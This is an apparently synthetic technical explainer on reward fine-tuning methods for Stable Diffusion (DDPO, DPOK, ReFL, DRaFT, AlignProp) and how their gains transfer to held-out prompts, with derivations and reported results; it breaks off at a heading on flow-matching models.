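# Reward fine-tuning of text-to-image diffusion models, tested on held-out prompts

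## What is fine-tuned, what is rewarded and what a held-out prompt tests

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, the prompt, by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. Its developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images, a stage called pretraining. Reward fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training. The model generates images, a formula or another model assigns each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to increase the rewards. Five methods for this appeared in 2023: DDPO, DPOK, ReFL, AlignProp and DRaFT. All of them started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, openly available models that newer ones have since surpassed.

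Researchers often fine-tuned a model on a few dozen prompts, some of which were just the name of an animal. Users will type other prompts, so the researchers also tested the model on held-out prompts, which were not used in fine-tuning.

### From noise to image

Pretraining teaches the network to recognise noise. A training program takes an image, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and has the network predict that noise from the mixture and the caption. The quantity it minimises is

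$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ the text and $\theta$ the network's weights.

To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise, $x_T$. At every step, the network's noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta$, gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the fixed proportions of image and noise at that step. The early estimates are poor, so the sampler (the rule that leads from one step to the next) combines the estimate with slightly less noise than before and feeds the result back into the network. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (DDPO), and Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable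 Rewards* (DRaFT), both used 50 steps. Some fine-tuning methods depend on whether the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. The sampler DDIM, in the form Clark and colleagues used, adds none, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole image. When a sampler does add noise, each step is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the network's output.

In *ImageReward*, the paper that introduced ReFL, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how soon an image takes shape. They ran a 40-step sampler on one prompt from different starting noise and scored the clean-image estimates along the way. Up to about step 15, all the estimates scored badly. Good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the better and worse images were generally distinguishable.

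Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder turns the image into a smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the model, height and width each shrink by a factor of 8 and the latent has four channels. This reduces a 512 by 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The denoising steps work on the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end.

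The prompt enters through a text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared vector space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a dog". The encoder converts the prompt into a row of vectors, roughly one per word. The denoising network, a type called a UNet, then draws on these vectors through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

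Each location in the latent supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each word vector supplies a key and a value. The better a location's query matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to that location.

The text encoder was fixed during pretraining, and Black and colleagues kept it fixed during fine-tuning, along with the image encoder and decoder. They changed only the UNet. The word "toaster" still produces the same vectors as before, but the UNet now processes them with changed weights, which it uses for every prompt.

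### Guidance and LoRA

Stable Diffusion's images owe much of their quality to a device called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to denoise both with and without a description, by blanking out the description at random during training. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, CompVis dropped the text 10% of the time. At generation the network makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation of Black and colleagues:

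$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)$$

At $w=1$, the formula gives the ordinary prediction. Black and colleagues used $w=5$, which is five times the prediction with the prompt minus four times the prediction without it. Ho and Salimans write the coefficients as $1+w$ and $w$ instead of $w$ and $w-1$, so the same setting is $w=4$ in their notation. Clark and colleagues also write $1+w$, and report a weight of 7.5.

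Stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. The guidance weight therefore has to stay constant when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, or the effect of a change in guidance will be mistaken for an effect of the reward. The technique spread quickly. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it.

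LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way of changing a large network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and add a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

with $B$ of size $d \times r$, $A$ of size $r \times k$, and $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and $r=4$, that means training 6,144 numbers in place of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from precisely the pretrained model. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned this way. Black and colleagues adjusted all the UNet's weights in their main experiments and used LoRA only for a comparison with DPOK.

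### The rewards

An image-only reward is computed without the prompt, so a picture of a mountain gets the same score whether the prompt was for a mountain or a car. A prompt-dependent reward measures how well the picture matches the prompt.

The simplest image-only reward is file size after JPEG compression. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 so that only the image's content affects the size, and rewarded small files in one task and large files in another. They chose file size because web captions rarely mention it, so users can't ask for it in a prompt. Clark and colleagues needed a reward with a usable gradient, so they used the distance between an image and its compressed copy instead.

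The LAION aesthetic predictor, also image-only, estimates how a person would rate a picture from 1 to 10. It is a linear model on top of CLIP's image vectors. Schuhmann (2022) announced the predictor in *LAION-Aesthetics* and lists its training data as 176,000 rated AI-generated images, some 250,000 photographs from a competition website and a set of logos. Black and colleagues describe it as trained on 176,000 human ratings, which leaves out the photographs and logos. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and counted 428,632 training images, about 60% of them photographs. Eighteen volunteers rated the logos.

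In the audit, realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits scored well and abstract art scored poorly. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on a newer image generator, finds disproportionately high scores for anime and casual snapshots, and attributes them to training data from AI-art communities. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 60% share of photographs. The finding also rests on a small set of chosen pictures, whereas the audit scored about 330,000 works of art. Both find that the score depends heavily on the kind of picture, apart from how well it was made. The ERNIE-Image developers trained their own scoring model.

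Black and colleagues used two existing models to reward images that match their prompts. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers a question such as "what is happening in this image?", and BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, compares the answer with the prompt. They used BERTScore's recall variant, which measures how much of the prompt the answer covers. The reward depends on the prompt, and a detail in the image can affect the reward only if LLaVA's answer includes it.

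ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore are prompt-dependent too, and each learned from people choosing between images:

- ImageReward builds on BLIP, another model of images and text. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness and then rank them, which gave 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts from real users. On test prompts it picked the image people preferred 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Single annotators agreed with one another about as often.
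- HPSv2 is a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned on 798,090 human choices over 433,760 pairs of images, as *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports.
- PickScore learned from similar choices between two images for one prompt. Like HPSv2, it measures how close the image's vector lies to the prompt's.

### What the objective leaves open

Whatever the reward $r$, the methods share a goal. They look for weights that maximise the expected reward

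$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\left[r(x_0, c)\right]$$

that is, the average over prompts $c$ from some distribution $p(c)$ and over the images $x_0$ that the model makes for them. The distribution is one "of our choosing", as Black and colleagues put it. For the aesthetic reward they chose 45 common animals with equal probability, so $J$ is the plain average of 45 numbers, one for each animal.

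"Toaster" is not one of the 45 training prompts, so its probability is zero and no image generated for it contributes to $J$. Suppose two fine-tuned models produce identical images for all 45 animals, but when prompted with "toaster", one produces a good picture and the other produces grey static. Both models have the same $J$, so the objective does not distinguish between them. An image-only reward doesn't change this. It could score a picture of a toaster, but during training it only scores images generated from the 45 prompts.

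So any effect on a held-out prompt, good or bad, must come from the structure of the network, what pretraining left in it, or the path the training algorithm takes. Black and colleagues remark that one would have expected fine-tuning to affect only the prompts it used. Some methods add terms to the reward objective. ReFL, for instance, also keeps training on ordinary captioned images, which trains the model to keep drawing held-out subjects such as toasters properly, but not to draw them in a way that scores higher.

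### Four kinds of held-out prompt

Prompts that researchers call "unseen" vary widely in how similar they are to the fine-tuning prompts. The first three rows below are from Black and colleagues, and the last is from Clark and colleagues.

| What is new | Fine-tuning prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the same category | 45 common animals | 38 other animals |
| A category of object | 45 common animals | 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster, a chair or a coffee cup |
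| An activity or attribute | Animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes | "a duck taking an exam" |
| The prompt collection | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 |

A new animal is the mildest change to a prompt. The picture will probably still show one creature in the middle of a scene, and whatever raised the score for a fox may well raise it for a badger. How mild the change is also depends on how many animals were in the training list. For the file-size reward, Black and colleagues used all 398 animal categories in the ImageNet image collection, which leaves few familiar animals to hold out. Prompts about everyday objects remove fur, eyes and outdoor settings, so they test whether the effect of fine-tuning is limited to animals.

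Activities and attributes (a colour, a number, a place) matter mostly for prompt-dependent rewards, where the model has to get a relation right. Making images more attractive in general will not teach the model to show a duck taking an exam. A prompt can also be new in only one part. "A capybara washing dishes" has a new animal and a familiar activity, while "a duck taking an exam" has a familiar animal and a new activity. Success on the first is weak evidence of success on the second.

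Prompts from a new collection may differ from the training prompts in subject, length, vocabulary and the use of strings of style words, all at once. But two large collections can overlap, so switching datasets does not guarantee a harder test. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and tested on 466 other prompts from the same collection and 90 deliberately difficult ones from a separate benchmark.

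Clark and colleagues also fine-tuned on PickScore and evaluated with HPSv2. This test is easy to confuse with the previous ones, but it changes the model that scores the images, and a fine-tuned model can pass it on the same prompts it was trained on.

### Unseen in fine-tuning, familiar from pretraining

The subjects in these prompts are not new to the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on LAION-2B, about two billion web images with English captions, and on subsets of it. Toasters, capybaras and exams all appear there many times. A held-out prompt therefore tests whether a change learned on cats and dogs carries over to a subject the model could already draw, not whether fine-tuning taught it a new subject. Unusual combinations are closer to new, since the pretraining data may include many images of ducks and many of exams but hardly any of the two together.

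The LAION predictor used as the aesthetic reward was also used to select images for Stable Diffusion 1.4's pretraining. The last 225,000 steps used only images that it had scored at 5 or more, a subset of 600 million according to Schuhmann. The model had therefore learned from high-scoring images of every sort of subject long before anyone fine-tuned it on this reward.

Xu and colleagues warn that MS-COCO, a popular test set of captioned photographs, may have leaked into some models' pretraining data. Investigators could search for such leaks in Stable Diffusion 1 because the LAION data had a public search tool. This is often impossible for newer models. For example, Taylor and colleagues note that the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describes its data only as wide and varied.

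### Retained gain

To compare results across rewards with different scales, it helps to ask what share of the improvement survives on held-out prompts. Write $S$ for the average reward on a set of prompts. The retained gain is

$$\frac{S_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\text{held-out}) - S_{\text{pretrained}}(\text{held-out})}{S_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\text{comparison}) - S_{\text{pretrained}}(\text{comparison})}$$

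where the comparison prompts are usually the fine-tuning prompts.

In an invented example, fine-tuning raises the aesthetic score from 5.9 to 7.9 on the fine-tuning prompts, a gain of 2.0 points, and from 5.2 to 6.7 on held-out prompts, a gain of 1.5. The retained gain is the held-out gain divided by the gain on the fine-tuning prompts, or 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. A value of 1 would mean that the score rose equally on both sets, zero that it did not change on held-out prompts, and a negative value that it fell on them.

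The calculation needs four measurements, including the pretrained model's score on the held-out prompts, which is tempting to skip. If someone assumed that the model started from 5.9 there too, the calculated held-out gain would fall to 0.8 and the retained gain to 0.4, making a fairly successful transfer look poor.

Starting scores do differ this much between subjects. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, the Metropolitan Museum's European paintings had a median aesthetic score of 5.73, while its Greek and Roman art, which is mostly physical objects, had a median of 4.29. In a small sample they inspected by eye, all 27 images scoring 6.5 or more showed landscapes, cities or people, while half of the 40 scoring below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. These are museum pieces and web images, so they don't establish Stable Diffusion's own starting score for "toaster", but they are reason enough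 not to use the score for "horse" in its place.

ImageReward, a preference reward, is trained by comparing two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the same prompt $T$, and its loss depends only on the difference $f(T,x_i) - f(T,x_j)$. Adding an amount to $f$ that depends only on the prompt does not change the loss, so training does not determine whether a score of 0.5 on one prompt is as good as 0.5 on another. This amount cancels out when measuring a gain on a fixed set of prompts, because the gain is a difference between scores on the same prompts.

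The scores Xu and colleagues give for pretrained models show the effect. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.13 on real users' prompts and −0.09 on MS-COCO captions, while DALL-E 2 rose from 0.21 on the users' prompts to 0.54 on the captions. Some of the difference may be due to settings, since the MS-COCO images were smaller and were generated with tuned guidance weights.

The ratio treats a gain from 5 to 6 as equal to a gain from 7 to 8, though the second may be harder to achieve. It is also unreliable early in training, when both gains are small. For the prompt "wolf", Black and colleagues report a pretrained aesthetic score of 5.95 with a standard error of 0.03 over 50 images. If the score after fine-tuning is equally precise, the gain has a standard error of about 0.04, which is about 2% of a gain of 2.0 but about 40% of a gain of 0.1.

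## How the five methods change the model's weights

All five methods raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ through many small changes to the weights. The direction of each change comes from the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, which gives how fast $J$ changes with each weight. This gradient is awkward to compute because each weight affects the reward through dozens of denoising steps. DDPO and DPOK estimate it from the rewards of sampled images. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp use backpropagation, which differentiates the reward and works backwards through the sampler.

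### The baseline: reward-weighted regression

An older approach, reward-weighted regression (RWR), keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data. The model generates images and then trains on them as if they were captioned photographs, with the better ones counting for more. Black and colleagues used it as the baseline for DDPO. Their weight for an image $x_0$ with prompt $c$ is

$$w(x_0, c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(\beta\, r(x_0, c))$$

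where $Z$ normalises the weights and $\beta$ controls how strongly they favour high rewards. With $\beta = 0.2$, the setting they used, an image whose reward is one unit higher counts $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as much. They also tried an all-or-nothing version that keeps the top tenth of the images for each prompt and discards the rest. Each round used 10,000 fresh images and 400 weight updates.

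The theory behind RWR fits image models poorly. In reinforcement learning, weighting an action's log-probability by its exponentiated reward approximately maximises the expected reward, within a limit on how far the model may drift. Here the action is a whole image, and nobody can compute $\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$ exactly, because it involves every denoising path that could have ended in $x_0$. The pretraining loss only bounds it. Black and colleagues therefore say that RWR optimises $J$ "only very approximately".

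When Black and colleagues used RWR with classifier-free guidance and trained only the prediction made with the prompt, the results deteriorated quickly after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight badly matched to the model, so the next round trained on worse images. They then held the guidance weight constant and used the guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ in the training loss as well as in the sampler. This means training also changes the prediction for the empty prompt, which contributes to images for every prompt.

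### DDPO: denoising as a series of decisions

Developers of language models had already used reinforcement learning to fit them to human preferences. Xu and colleagues considered the same route closed for latent diffusion models, because those methods need the probability of a complete output. Black and colleagues got around this by using the probabilities of single denoising steps. For a sampler that adds noise, these are bell curves with a known centre and width:

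$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\right)$$

($\sigma_t$ here is the width of the added noise.) This probability is exact and easy to differentiate.

They then describe image generation as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning. At each step, the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy latent. The action is the choice of the next latent, and the bell curve is the policy, the rule for making that choice. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals $r(x_0, c)$.

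The gradient follows in a few lines. A complete path from noise to image has the probability

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

and $J$ is the average of the reward over such paths. Differentiating that average with the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns it into another average, which sampled paths can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

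The logarithm converts the product into a sum, and $p(x_T)$ drops out because the starting noise doesn't depend on the weights. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it can be a file size or the output of any program. Black and colleagues call this version DDPO-SF, after the statistical term "score-function estimator".

For a bell curve, each term of the sum has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \left(\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta\right)^{\top}\frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta}{\sigma_t^2}$$

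The difference $x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta$ is the noise that the sampler added. The update moves $\mu_\theta$ in the direction of that noise if the image scores well, and in the opposite direction if it scores badly. The formula is undefined at $\sigma_t = 0$, so DDPO needs a sampler that adds noise at each step.

All 50 steps share one reward, so a step that didn't improve the image receives the same multiplier as the step that made it good. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a credit assignment problem. The method needs many sample images for the irrelevant updates to cancel out.

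#### Normalising the reward for each prompt

Aesthetic scores are all positive, so with the raw formula even a poor image would push the model towards the noise that produced it. Black and colleagues replace $r$ with

$$A = \frac{r(x_0, c) - m_c}{s_c}$$

where $m_c$ and $s_c$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $c$. Subtracting $m_c$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples, but it makes the estimate less noisy. Dividing by $s_c$ does alter the balance between prompts, in favour of those whose images differ little in score.

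With separate statistics for each prompt, pictures of horses are compared only with other pictures of horses. If horses scored higher than snakes on average, a single shared mean would reinforce mediocre pictures of horses and discourage good pictures of snakes. Subtracting each prompt's mean also removes the arbitrary offset that a preference reward such as ImageReward can have from prompt to prompt.

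#### Several updates from one batch

The gradient formula holds only for images that the current weights generated. DDPO-SF therefore makes one update from each batch of 256 images and then generates new ones. DDPO-IS, which uses importance sampling, divides the batch into four parts and makes four updates. After the first of these, the images come from slightly outdated weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and a ratio corrects for the difference:

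$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

The correction becomes inaccurate when the two sets of weights drift apart. DDPO limits the drift by clipping, as in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each step it maximises

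$$\min\left(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

Black and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-4}$, far below the usual range in reinforcement learning. A step from an above-average image stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.0001, and a step from a below-average image stops once its ratio drops below 0.9999.

DDPO-IS did slightly better than DDPO-SF for the same number of scored images, and both beat RWR at producing small files, large files and images with high aesthetic scores. RWR was at a disadvantage because it refreshed its images only every 10,000 samples. When Black and colleagues refreshed them more often, RWR improved up to a point and then got worse, and it never matched DDPO. Clark and colleagues report that the original DDPO paper used faulty code for the aesthetic reward, so its aesthetic results need correcting,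 though its file-size results don't depend on that code. They also report that a rerun by DDPO's developers reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images.

### DPOK: a penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, derived the same policy gradient independently and added KL regularisation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

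$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The divergence $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when $p$ often produces things that are improbable under $q$. The natural penalty would be the divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' image distributions, $\text{KL}(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}(x_0 \mid c))$, but this contains the probability of a finished image, which also rules out an exact version of RWR.

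Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound instead. Their proof first compares whole denoising paths. Throwing away information never increases a KL divergence, so the divergence between final images is at most the divergence between complete paths. The probability of a path is a product over steps, which makes its logarithm a sum:

$$\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}(x_0 \mid c)\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right)\right]$$

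Every term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same variance, so it reduces to $\lVert\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$, the scaled squared distance between the two models' predictions for one step. Keeping the sum small keeps the images close to the pretrained model's, but the sum can be above zero even when both models produce the same images, because they can reach those images by different paths.

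Write $D_t$ for the term of this sum that belongs to step $t$. DPOK minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r(x_0, c)] + \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t\right]$$

with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.01$ in the main experiments. The update isn't the exact gradient of this objective. A change in the weights alters the divergence at each noisy latent, and it also alters which latents the model passes through. DPOK accounts only for the change at each latent. The other part would require adding up the divergences along each path as a kind of extra reward, and Fan and colleagues found that training worked well without it.

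The penalty, like the reward, is averaged only over the fine-tuning prompts. It therefore protects held-out subjects only indirectly, by limiting how far the shared weights move.

DPOK can also train a small network, called a baseline, to estimate the final reward from a partly denoised latent. Subtracting this estimate from $r$ serves the same purpose as subtracting the per-prompt mean in DDPO. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", the baseline raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51.

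#### Online and supervised fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with a supervised method close to a single round of RWR. They generated 20,000 images with the pretrained model, scored them once, and trained on this fixed set with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x_0, c)\,\lVert x_0 - f_\theta\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f_{\text{pre}} - f_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

where $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{pre}}$ are the clean-image predictions of the fine-tuned and pretrained models. The $\gamma$ term is the supervised counterpart of the KL penalty.

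DPOK also used 20,000 images, but it generated them during training, ten at a time, with the latest weights. If the pretrained model almost never draws four wolves for "four wolves in the park", the fixed set contains hardly any such images, and supervised training can only imitate those few. Online training can build on partial success, because once images of three wolves become common, images of four will turn up more often, and the reward model can then score them. Online training also applies the KL penalty to the new images, whereas supervised training applies it only to the fixed set.

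DPOK reached a higher ImageReward than supervised training on all four prompts tested, with a separate model trained for each. Eight raters also preferred its images for both quality and agreement with the prompt. These tests used the fine-tuning prompts themselves, so they compare the optimisers but do not measure transfer to other prompts.

Black and colleagues later ran DDPO on four prompts nearly identical to DPOK's, using a single model for all four and no KL penalty, and outscored DPOK after the same number of images (20,000). This doesn't show that the penalty is useless or harmful, because they took DPOK's scores from its paper and used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ against DPOK's $10^{-5}$, which may account for much of the difference.

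### ReFL: one differentiable step near the end

A preference model such as ImageReward is a neural network, so its score has a derivative with respect to every pixel. Policy gradients make no use of this. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses it for a single denoising step. One round goes as follows:

1. Update the weights once with the ordinary pretraining loss on captioned images.
2. Take a prompt and fresh noise, and choose a random stopping point between steps 30 and 40 of a 40-step sampler.
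3. Denoise up to that point without keeping the intermediate results that differentiation would need.
4. Run the UNet once more, this time keeping them, and go straight to the estimate of the clean image.
5. Decode and score this estimate, then backpropagate through the reward model, the decoder and that one UNet evaluation to the weights.

The reward part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\phi\left(r(c, g_\theta(c))\right)\right]$$

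where $g_\theta(c)$ is the predicted image, $\lambda = 10^{-3}$, and $\phi$ converts a reward into a loss. Xu and colleagues give $\phi$ as ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Since training minimises the loss, ReLU has to act on something that falls as the reward rises, for instance a target score minus the reward.

The stopping point is late because ImageReward can distinguish the better images only after about 30 of the 40 steps. This is probably because the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is blurry early in sampling. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (Ding and Jin, 2024) defines the network's target as the expected noise given the current latent, so $\hat{x}_0$ is approximately the average of all the clean images that could have produced that latent. At that stage, a noisy latent for the prompt "dog" is compatible with dogs in many positions and settings, and their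 average is a blur. ImageReward was trained on finished pictures, so it rates all such blurs poorly and can hardly rank them. As the noise decreases, fewer images remain compatible with the latent, and the average sharpens into one particular dog.

ReFL uses the pretraining loss as its regulariser. Unlike a KL penalty, this loss pulls the model towards 625,000 real captioned images from LAION. Xu and colleagues selected those images by aesthetic score, so the loss also biases the model towards images with high aesthetic scores.

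### DRaFT: where to cut the gradient

With a noise-free sampler, image generation is a differentiable function of the weights, the prompt and the starting noise. In the basic version of DRaFT, Clark and colleagues backpropagate the reward through all 50 steps. Storing every intermediate result of 50 UNet evaluations would take too much memory, so they keep only the latent at the start of each step and recompute the rest during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing.

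The other versions come from one extra operation, the stop-gradient. It leaves a number unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. Applied to the latent $x_t$, it prevents the gradient from reaching any earlier step. Moving it along the sampler gives four methods:

| Position of the stop-gradient | Method |
|---|---|
| At the starting noise, so that all 50 steps count | DRaFT |
| $K$ steps before the end | DRaFT-K |
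| One step before the end, with extra noisy copies of the image | DRaFT-LV |
| At a random late step, followed by a jump to the clean-image estimate | ReFL |

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") reuses each finished image. It adds the small amount of fresh noise that belongs to the last step, denoises the result once and computes the reward gradient again. Clark and colleagues did this twice per image and summed the gradients. This took about 10% more computation than DRaFT-1 and roughly doubled the learning speed.

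ReFL with its random range reduced to the final step is the same as DRaFT-1. Xu and colleagues report that keeping only the last step's gradient made training very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues, however, report that DRaFT-1 was stable and slightly better than ReFL, with HPSv2 scores of 0.347 for DRaFT-1, 0.343 for ReFL and 0.270 for the pretrained model. Clark and colleagues' set-up differed in several ways, including the use of LoRA and a cap on gradient size, and neither group isolated the cause of the conflicting results.

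#### Why longer backpropagation did worse

Backpropagating through more steps gives a more faithful gradient of $J$, so one might expect better results. Clark and colleagues found the reverse when they fine-tuned on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates:

| Steps backpropagated ($K$) | HPSv2 score on test prompts |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

DRaFT-LV reached 0.354. The reason they suggest is that gradients explode as $K$ grows. By the chain rule, the contribution of step $t$ is

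$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{t-2}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

which contains one factor for each step between $t$ and the finished image. If every factor stretched the gradient by 10%, a made-up figure, the contribution of the earliest step would be $1.1^{49}$ or about 107 times as large as without the stretching. A few early steps can then dominate the sum. The measured directions fit this: for $K$ above 30, the gradient was almost at right angles to that of DRaFT-1.

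With backpropagation through all 50 steps, tightly capping the length of the gradient improved training substantially, while a loose cap hurt it. DRaFT-1 trained almost equally well under every cap. Capping didn't fully close the gap with DRaFT-1, possibly because it shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

DRaFT-K makes the gradient manageable by ignoring how the weights act through the earlier steps, which also makes it biased. Those steps still change because all steps use the same weights. To keep the full objective without the long chain of derivatives, Clark and colleagues also tried deterministic policy gradient, which uses a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished latent. It outperformed DRaFT with all 50 steps but not the truncated versions, partly because the predictions were poor early in sampling.

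DRaFT has no KL term by default. When Clark and colleagues added one, they used $\beta_{\text{KL}}\lVert\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$ at the last denoising step, which is DPOK's squared distance written in terms of predicted noise. LoRA allows two other ways to keep the model close to the pretrained one. Weight decay shrinks the added matrices towards zero during training. After training, a user can scale them down, so that a layer computes $W_0x + sBAx$ with $s$ below 1.

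### AlignProp: a random number of steps

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, started from the same full backpropagation and ran into diversity collapse within two passes through the training prompts. Cutting the gradient at a fixed point would have avoided this, but they were concerned that the model would then learn only from the last few steps. AlignProp draws the number of steps $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update:

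$$\widehat{\nabla}_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial x_k}{\partial \theta}, \qquad K \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 50)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative reward of the finished image, averaged over prompts.

Randomly varying the cut-off is an idea from work on recurrent networks, where it can remove the bias of truncation. Some bias remains in the formula as Prabhudesai and colleagues print it. If $K$ takes each whole number from 0 to 50 equally often, the term for $k = 25$ enters about half of the updates and the term for $k = 50$ only one in 51, and the formula doesn't scale up the rarer terms to compensate. On average, AlignProp therefore follows a gradient that gives less weight to early denoising steps, which may also keep it stable.

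The practical obstacle to full backpropagation through Stable Diffusion was memory, which Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate at about a terabyte for a single image. Training LoRA matrices instead of the original weights halves that. Adding gradient checkpointing reduces it to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU, but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

In the AlignProp paper's ablation, longer backpropagation gave better results. After 100 epochs (passes through the prompts), AlignProp's random $K$ averaged 3.30 on HPSv2, compared with 3.14 for a fixed $K$ of 10 and 2.91 for $K = 1$. These scores are on a scale ten times that of Clark and colleagues, so the $K = 1$ score is equivalent to 0.291 on their scale, where their own $K = 1$ run reached 0.347. The prompts and the length of training differ, but a gap this large suggests that the AlignProp paper's $K = 1$ run scored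 far below what that setting can achieve. Nobody in 2023 compared a random $K$ with DRaFT-LV under equal conditions.

### What changes for flow-matching models

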